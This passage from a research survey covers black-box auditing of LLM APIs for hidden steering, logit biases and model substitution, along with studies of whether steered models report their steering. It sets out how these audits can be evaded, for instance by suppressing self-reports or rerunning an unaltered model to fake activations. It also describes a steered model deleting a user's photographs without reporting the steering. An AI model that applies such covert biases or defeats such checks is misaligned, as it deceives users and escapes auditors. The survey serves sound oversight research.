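This is the only one of the five general tests described here whose designers measured its power against a logit bias. The bias was a watermark that adds 2.5 to the logits of a pseudo-random set of tokens, which depends on the preceding token. The test detected the watermark every time in Llama-3 8B but only 54% of the time in Llama-3.1 70B and 43% in Gemma-2 9B. A hidden loyalty, such as a bias of +0.5 on one product's name, would probably be harder to detect. It is far weaker than the watermark, which multiplied the odds of its favoured tokens by about 12 at every position,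 and it matters only where the model might name a product.

The test can also miss some biases however many answers it compares. Gao and colleagues show that their measure depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, so two different models can have a $D$ of zero. Suppose a user asks an assistant for one remark about either of two products, and it writes "A is reliable", "A is expensive", "B is reliable" and "B is expensive" equally often. A provider could make every answer favour A by having the assistant write only "A is reliable" and "B is expensive", each half the time. The first word would still be "A" half the time and the last word would still be "reliable" half the time, so $D$ would be zero. A measure that counted shared phrases would detect the change, but in the experiments such measures generally needed more answers.

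*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because their serving software differed.

### Ranking each answer against a reference

Model equality testing repeats its prompts, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and answer with the unaltered model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The prompts are ordinary questions from real conversations with ChatGPT.

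The auditor runs the reference model 100 times on each prompt and scores every answer. To score an answer, the program lists the reference model's candidate tokens at each position from most to least probable, finds the rank of the token that appeared, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. If $s_i$ is the score of the endpoint's answer to prompt $i$ and $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the $m$ reference answers, the endpoint's percentile is

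$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Percentiles from an honest endpoint should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An endpoint that often picks unlikely tokens would have too many percentiles near 1. The test sorts the $n$ percentiles from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(n)}$, and measures how far they are from an even spread:

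$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

One test compares 100 answers of up to 30 tokens from the endpoint with 10,000 from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that answered only some requests with an altered model, and averaged the test's power over shares from 0 to 100%. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, between 0.39 and 0.64 for models rounded to 4 bits per number, and at most 0.13 for 8 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning, replacement by another model and changes in temperature. The researchers did not try steering or a logit bias, and their hidden instructions were well-known jailbreaks that drastically change a model's manner. A subtler instruction, such as one to prefer a particular supplier, might leave most of the text unchanged.

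The scoring method makes a bias between two names particularly hard to detect. When the reference model ranks A and B first and second, choosing one over the other changes the logarithm of the rank at that position by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Ordinary variation in the other 29 tokens of a 30-token response could easily hide this change, which shifts the average by only 0.023. The researchers did not test the method against a provider that knew how it worked.

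### Watching for changes over time

An auditor without the weights can use the endpoint's own past as the reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities it returns. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the hardware processes different users' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests, once for the earlier period and once for the later one, and calculates

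$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens returned. The program then shuffles the requests between the two periods many times to find out how large $S$ gets by chance.

To compare detectors, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, and applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some alterations were as slight as one step of fine-tuning on one conversation, and others removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector gives an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670. At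 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing.

This sensitivity does little to help detect a logit bias on a company's name. If a model gives product A a one-in-a-million chance after the letter "x", a bias of +0.5 on A lowers the log probability of every other token by less than a millionth. A trigger in the serving code would have no effect on that request. A steering vector applied to every request should be easier to detect, because it would alter the calculation behind every token, but TinyChange contains no steered models. Chauvin and colleagues consider one change to the logits, in which a provider shortens answers by raising the bias on the token that ends them. They accept that their test could miss it, and consider such changes rare.

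The same group's later detector needs no log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the logit of one is $d$ higher than that of the other, and both are far ahead of the rest, the model picks the higher one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

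where $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.001, a tie gives each token 50%, but a lead of only 0.01 gives the higher token 99.995%. A tiny change to the model therefore turns a coin toss into a near certainty. If one token already leads by a wide margin, the same change has no visible effect.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and small variations between runs make them fairly common. The researchers sent short random prompts to 131 commercial endpoints at temperature zero, three times each, and kept any prompt that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of the endpoints. To check for a change, they compared three new answers to each of five such prompts with 50 recorded earlier. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three new answers will all agree a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five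 prompts by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. On TinyChange, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the detector scored 0.9, while model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost.

Border inputs could also expose a bias towards one company, though these experiments did not try this. An auditor with the reference weights could collect ten questions on which the reference model gives companies A and B almost equal probability, and send them to the service at temperature zero. Ordinary software differences might break the ties, but they should not consistently favour A. A tiny logit bias towards A would break all ten ties in A's favour, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. This would work only if the bias is active on the questions asked and the service applies the temperature setting.

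### Allowing for honest differences in settings

Tests that use a reference model can all mistake an honest provider's settings for manipulation. Honest providers choose different temperatures, add standing instructions or apply repetition penalties, and they rarely document these choices. If a reference model recommends A 55% of the time, B 35% and everything else 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises A's share to 62%. An auditor who ignored this could accuse an honest company of favouring A.

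Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for such differences. It looks for providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. An honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs the advertised model on the returned text to measure how surprising each token is. The score for an answer of $L$ tokens is

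$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t - H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprisal the model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. All three depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. The program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

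To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 honest configurations and counted how many answers scored above 3 in each. They used the highest 95th percentile of these counts, which was five to eight answers out of 200. Across 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the developer's own platform served it with default settings, even with 400 requests. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16.

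Model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution when the designers of the competing test gave them thresholds that covered the same honest configurations. These designers adapted the older methods and compared all three tests only on short answers. The result still suggests that the older tests' published power depends partly on the auditor knowing the provider's settings.

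Allowing for honest settings makes a test less sensitive to hidden controls that resemble them. The honest configurations include presence and repetition penalties, which lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. When the configurations left out these penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. If steering made every answer a little more or less predictable, the change might look like a different temperature setting. The test would also miss a bias towards A in the accounting example, because the reference model assigns A and B equal probability. Both names have a surprisal of 0.80, so replacing one with the other leaves the score unchanged.

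The table compares the five tests. The last two columns list only changes on which their designers tried them.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Typical cost | Tested on | Steering or logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers and a reference model | 250 answers, under $1 | Quantization, fine-tuning, substitution | Only a watermark with a bias of 2.5 |
| Rank-based uniformity | Answers and reference weights | 100 answers, plus 10,000 run locally | Quantization, fine-tuning, substitution, hidden prompts, sampling settings | No |
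| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities and earlier records | $0.14 a year, hourly | Fine-tuning, removed weights, random noise | No |
| Border inputs | Answers at temperature zero and earlier records | $2.20 a year, hourly | Fine-tuning, removed weights, random noise | No |
| API-TAIL | Answers and reference weights | 200 answers, under $0.16 | Partial substitution | No, and it treats repetition penalties as honest |

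### Tests for watermarks

Watermarks are the only kind of logit manipulation for which researchers have built dedicated outside tests. Some watermarks leave a pattern that no ordinary model would produce, so an auditor can look for it without a reference. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues tested, the preceding token determines which words receive the bonus of 2.5. Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose between two words that are equally likely without a watermark, and puts a different meaningless word before the choice each time. An unmarked model would choose each about half the time, whatever the meaningless word. A watermarked model would choose the first word about 92% of the time after some meaningless words, 8% after others and 50% after the rest.

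*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents statistical tests for watermarks that need only a model's ordinary answers, and applies them to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. It uses the developers' interface for efficiency, but the tests would also work through the public web page. Some of the tests are for watermarks that depend on a cache (a record of recent use), and these assume that the service clears the cache after 1,000 seconds.

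These methods don't work on a hidden loyalty. A constant bias of +0.5 towards product A would raise its share from 50% to about 62% after every meaningless word, and the auditor would again need a reference to distinguish that steady preference from the model's own opinion. None of these tests can find a cryptographically undetectable watermark either, though repeated questions might reveal SynthID-Text.

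### What the tests found on live services

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, all serving Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and a commonly used rounded version, and they repeated each test ten times. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon's. Some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, for instance, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, which discloses this, he did not share the work with the company before publication.

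A test that detects a difference does not show what caused it, and the cause may be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues ran model equality testing on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the test detected a difference every time. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, and after they restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Chauvin and colleagues have the longest record. They checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three affected open models, which people might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

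This monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if $S$ rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The 37 cases are therefore large, abrupt changes, and the method would have missed a mild steering vector that a company introduced gradually.

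Few endpoints allow this kind of monitoring. The researchers sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including those for all the available xAI models and several from OpenAI. Access can also become more expensive without notice. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token checks impossible there. The checks still worked on OpenAI's own interface.

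The border-input detector found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, a change on 29 January, when the company began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model twice its size. Because the company had announced the change, this result shows that the detector works on live services, not that the company was hiding anything.

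Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The changes were to text the model reads, but an employee who can alter a service's hidden prompt without approval might also be able to alter its sampler.

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of the other incident, in which three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that large changes can escape notice. The faults were accidental, and nobody had tried to make the faulty answers look normal.

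Regular outside tests might have shortened those weeks, but not by much with the methods above. API-TAIL can usually detect when 10% of answers come from another model, but it needs the weights, and Anthropic does not release Claude's. The border-input detector needs no weights, but it makes only 15 requests per check. If the service had sent each request to a server at random, the fault at its peak would have affected two or three of those 15 answers on average. The detector was tested on changes that affect every answer, so two or three affected answers could easily have passed for chance.

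## Asking the model whether it is being steered

Statistical tests need many answers, and most also need a reference model or a record of the service's past behavior. An easier option for a user who suspects steering is to ask the assistant. Researchers have studied a laboratory version of this question since 2025. They add a vector for some concept to a model's activations, ask the model whether it detects anything unusual, and compare its reply with the one it gives without the vector.

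### Lindsey's experiments with Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic first announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey built vectors for 50 random words by contrasting the activations for each word with the average for others. He added a vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply.

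A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before the injected word appeared, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "ocean" three times could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

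Opus 4.1 therefore failed about four times in five under the most favourable settings. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied detecting one. Strong injections took over the reply. For example, a vector for "dust" led the model to describe a speck of dust. Some denials showed signs of the injection, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also described what the injections felt like, but Lindsey warns that it may have invented these details.

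The result depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but just two of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### Whether "yes" is more than a push towards agreement

Lindsey tested whether these results arose because an injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. He injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed detection merely to get a chance to talk about the concept. When a variant of the prompt let the model discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors produced reports of detection only when they were longer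 than the concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

The objection is correct for at least one small model. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how far an injection moved Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes":

$$\Delta = \left[z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}\right]_{\text{injected}} - \left[z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}\right]_{\text{baseline}}$$

They calculated $\Delta$ for the question about injected thoughts and, as a control, for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) had earlier used the same kind of control. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two values were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006. The injection raised "yes" by almost the same amount for both kinds of question, so this model's "yes" didn't indicate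 whether it was being steered.

Hahami and colleagues then asked the model a question that a general push towards "yes" would not help it answer. They showed it several sentences, injected a vector during one of them, and asked which one it was. With five sentences, Llama 8B was right about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength, compared with 20% for guessing. But the experimenters picked those settings after seeing the results. Averaged over all settings, the same model found the right sentence among ten only 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it was right 44.1% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

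Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task harder by adding "none" as a possible answer and scoring only the first token of the reply. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the correct position out of ten 44% to 66% of the time, on concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. With random vectors of equal length, the models scored below chance. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported an injection in about 3% of unaltered runs when the possible answers were letters in their usual order, but in 87% when they were digits in shuffled order.

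Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using control questions that closely resembled the real one, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the steered model said yes to this as often as it did about itself, so they focused on the layers where it did not. Even at one of these layers, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The question about its own injected thoughts still got more yes answers than any control at those layers. There is therefore still an effect in these larger models, but a single "yes" from a steered model is weak evidence that it has detected an injected thought.

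In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that some models can tell runs with altered activations from normal ones, but dispute what the models are responding to. In the usual design, the altered runs are the only unusual ones, so they added runs that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, labelled many of these runs as injections. When the researchers offered "altered text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

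A user would not much mind whether the model's report came from true introspection or from a general response to irregularity. A model that flagged hidden instructions as well as steering would be more useful to someone looking for a hidden loyalty. But a model that responds to irregularity in general could also flag a prompt that is odd but honest.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

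A model's report that it is being steered would expose a loyalty only if it named the beneficiary. Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that a model that detects an injection often cannot identify the injected concept. They tested 821 concepts and counted only replies that were coherent enough to judge. Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%.

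The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, these guesses should have resembled the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald also inserted the injected word into the model's own earlier reply, which raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by no more than 11.4. When they stopped steering before the reply began, correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that a steered model names the concept correctly mainly because the vector makes it more likely to say the word.

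*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best of 24 prompts, the probabilities near the model's last layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right answer. The model almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this design does not clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being pushed to say it. The distinction matters in practice for a hidden loyalty, because a vector that made the model name its beneficiary whenever someone asked about steering would serve the provider poorly and be easy to replace.

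### Signals that do not reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking about it. Any evidence of the steering therefore had to come from the activations stored for the earlier text. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to its intermediate layers to get the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% about 60 layers into the 64-layer model, but the last two or three layers lowered it again.

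Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. That probability barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it changed more for these questions than for the question about injection. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A user could not know which preamble made a particular assistant's answers more reliable.

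*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a partial explanation of the suppression, based on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and inhibit later "gate" features, which normally make the model answer no. Resetting the gates to their unsteered level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper traces the mechanism to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. Before this training, the model answered yes about 42% of the time with or without an injection.

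Refusal training also suppresses reports of steering, apparently by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model also named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, though this too was an increase. The researchers then used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is permanently added at one layer. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. These gains suggest that ordinary tests underestimate what models could report. They also mean that one constant vector, the kind of control a provider might secretly use, can largely determine whether a model reports being steered.

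### Training a model to report steering

*Steering Awareness* trained seven open models to detect steering and name the injected concept. Each model was trained on 500 concepts, whose vectors were added at the last token of the prompt at strengths between 0.5 and 16. Half of the detection examples contained an injection for the model to name. A quarter paired an injection with a prompt that suggested a different concept, and the rest contained random noise or no injection. Ordinary instruction-following examples made up half of the training data, to preserve the models' other abilities.

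The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections on 121 new concepts, up from 7.9% before training. It named the concept in 71.2%. No trained model raised a false alarm on unaltered inputs. Results varied widely, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%.

The paper explains why weak steering should be hard to detect. If the activations vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped pattern described by the matrix $\Sigma$, the strength of the evidence is

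$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} v}$$

The formula compares the push $\alpha v$ with the ordinary variation in its direction. When half the inputs are steered, the best possible detector would be right 97.7% of the time if the push is four standard deviations, but only 60% of the time if it is half a standard deviation. Gemma 2 9B's results were consistent with this, since it detected almost no injections at strengths below 1 and more than 90% at a strength of 2. Steering every token of a long answer would give a detector more evidence than steering one token, but the experiment did not test this.

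The trained models also recognised only the kind of vector they had learned from. The researchers rebuilt the vectors with other methods, made them the same length, and compared their directions with the originals.

| How the researchers built the vector | Cosine with the training kind | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
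| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

An auditor who persuaded a company to train its model this way would therefore catch a provider that used the expected steering method, but could miss one that used a different method.

The training had side effects. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength recovered some of the loss and kept detection intact. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. All five models tested also became easier to steer towards wrong answers, despite being trained to detect steering. Success rates rose by 4 to 25 points, partly because the trained models stayed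 fluent under strong steering that made the original models produce nonsense.

Hahami and colleagues trained smaller models to locate an injection, with milder side effects. Llama 1B's accuracy at finding the injected sentence among ten rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger, but accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

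### Steering that changes choices and goes unreported

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a hidden control. Ferrara steered three open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a "pain direction", a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states. He applied the vector while the model answered a neutral task, then asked the model what had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

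In a second condition, the model saw its own altered answer without being steered. The difference between the model's reports in the two conditions measures what its internal state adds to the evidence in the text. Ferrara matched the random comparison vectors to the pain vector by how much they disturbed the model's output, as Luo and colleagues did in their study of sycophancy. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier introspection studies matched vectors by length or meaning instead.

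In the two smaller models, the internal state added less than 2.5 points in 106 of 108 conditions. Qwen 2.5 32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Keeping the vector active during the question made little difference at the usual strength, and pain was named at most 1.9% of the time. Yet the steering strongly affected the model's choices. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen 2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness vector.

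The activations contained the information throughout. A simple probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and after training, the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. An unsteered model could also recognise the injected emotion by reading the steered answers. A suspicious user might therefore learn more by showing an assistant's answers to a different company's model than by questioning the assistant.

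Occasionally a model reveals steering without being asked. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the subject of a question in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. Steering that biases a recommendation gives a model less reason to correct itself, because naming product A in reply to a question about accounting programs is on topic.

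### What a self-report could say about a hidden loyalty

The serving stack applies a logit bias after the last layer, so the activations are the same as those of an unmodified model whose sampler happened to pick the same words. The model's only possible clue to the bias is that the words were unlikely. Lindsey found that Claude can use this clue. When he forced a model to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. But in the accounting example, the unmodified model already had a 45% chance of naming A, so choosing A would not look accidental.

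Steering leaves evidence in the activations, but a user who asks about it must rely on a report from the model that may be steered. Lindsey showed that such a report can be corrupted. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the planted word, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. A provider also has simpler methods. It could lower the logit of "yes" whenever a classifier detects a question about steering, or train a constant vector with the opposite effect to the one in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. It could also switch the steering off and reprocess the conversation before the model answers, leaving the model with only its own text as evidence, as in Ferrara's second condition.

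The published vectors are also poor stand-ins for one that would make a model favour someone. Most represent a single word, and Ferrara's changed decisions but not in anyone's favour. The researchers usually chose the layer and strength at which detection worked best, whereas a provider would choose the weakest steering that shifted enough answers and apply it only to certain topics.

A more informative experiment would steer a current model towards one real accounting program, only on questions about accounting software, and just enough to raise that program's share of recommendations from 45% to about 57%. After each recommendation, the researchers would ask the model which of ten named companies, if any, its answer had been steered to favour. They would compare its replies with those of an unsteered model, a model steered with an equally disruptive random vector, a model with a hidden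 instruction, and an unsteered model that reads the steered model's answer. They would keep the vector active during the follow-up question in some runs and remove it in others.

Counting recommendations against a reference model detects a bias of this size in about 125 answers, and self-reports would have to do better. If an unsteered model never named a company, a steered model would need to name the right one in only 2.4% of conversations to have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 125. But if an unsteered model named some company in 1% of conversations, it would have a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 125. Measuring a false-alarm rate well below 1% would take thousands of unsteered conversations, far more than the 100 or fewer in the published controls for the largest models. If self-reports did better than counting, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a second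 vector trained to suppress the reports.

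## Verifying the computation that produced an answer

An auditor can check the calculation that produced an answer instead of asking the model about its own state. The methods need different amounts of access, and three versions of the accounting example help show what each can catch. The company might add a constant bias of +0.5 to product A, apply a steering vector only to questions about accounting software, or alter the answers of a single customer.

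The easiest check uses a hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one number in the file changes the hash completely, so a matching hash shows that the file on the company's disk is the advertised one. But the hash would still match if the server loaded a different file, or if the software added a steering vector or a logit bias while the model was running. A steering vector for a model with 4,096 entries in its activations takes up about eight kilobytes, which a company can keep in a separate file, and a logit bias is a single number.

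### Replaying an answer with a trusted copy

A trusted party with its own copy of the weights could repeat the calculation and compare the results. The calculation can rarely be repeated exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order varies with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt sent 1,000 times, even though it always took the top-scoring token.

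Their method tolerates this noise by using the way most serving software picks a token. The sampler adds a random number $g_i$ to the logit $\ell_i$ of each token, scaled by the temperature $T$, and takes the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

A program generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The verifier runs the reference model over the prompt and the finished answer and calculates a score at each position:

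$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

Here $t^*$ is the token the provider sent and $\hat t$ is the one the verifier would have picked. The score is zero if the two match. Suppose tokens A and B both have a logit of 3.0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives A a random number of 0.4 and B one of 0.7. The unmodified model picks B, by 3.7 to 3.4. A provider that adds a bias of 0.5 to A's logit gets 3.9 for A and sends it, and the verifier records a score of 0.3.

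Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens distinguished a model rounded to 4 bits from an honestly served one almost perfectly. Rounding only the model's stored attention data to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also caught wrong seeds. In the 30-billion-parameter model, when the verifier had to allow for different types of graphics chip, the standard score missed both a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated fault that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Matching the hardware, or giving more weight to rare large scores, fixed this.

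They didn't try steering or a logit bias, but the formula suggests how a bias would appear. A bias of +0.5 changes the recommendation in about 12.4% of answers, always to A. In answers of 300 tokens, that is about one wrong token in 2,400, too few to notice among the honest mismatches in an average over all tokens. An auditor who checked only the token that names the product should see about six mismatches in 50 answers, all in favour of A. Rounding would cause about one, if honest mismatches are no more common at that token than elsewhere. By comparison, counting recommendations took about 125 answers. A steering vector should raise the scores in every answer it affects, but nobody has measured by how much.

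When only one customer receives altered answers, outside tests may miss the alteration because their new requests may not set off the trigger. A replay instead checks the answer the customer actually received, possibly months later. But the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the full text the model read, including any hidden instructions. The customer should also choose the seed, because a provider that chose it could try several and keep one that gave the answer it wanted.

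At temperature zero, the random numbers used in sampling have no effect, so anyone can already check services that run open models. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could be honest only at temperature zero to pass these checks.

A second version of the method compares activations instead of tokens. The provider multiplies the activation vector $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that shrinks it to a few numbers, and sends them with the answer. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

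$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Comparing the provider's activations with those from a reference run detected 4-bit rounding from only two tokens. Steering changes the activations directly, so it should also increase the distance between the two sets, but a provider can easily defeat the check by generating the answer with steering on, then running the unaltered model over the finished text and sending the activations from that second run. This would not help a provider that secretly uses a smaller model to save computing power, because it would have to run the larger one anyway, but a provider that steers has a different aim. Processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so the second run would add roughly 20% to 33% to the computing time. The token scores would still expose the steering, because the words would not match what the unaltered model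 would choose with the same seed.

### Proofs about a secret configuration

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights or hidden instructions, so they can't rerun the computation to check an answer. A cryptographic proof of inference is meant to let them check it without this information. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes some secret contents without revealing them. It can then prove that an answer follows from those contents. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about them.

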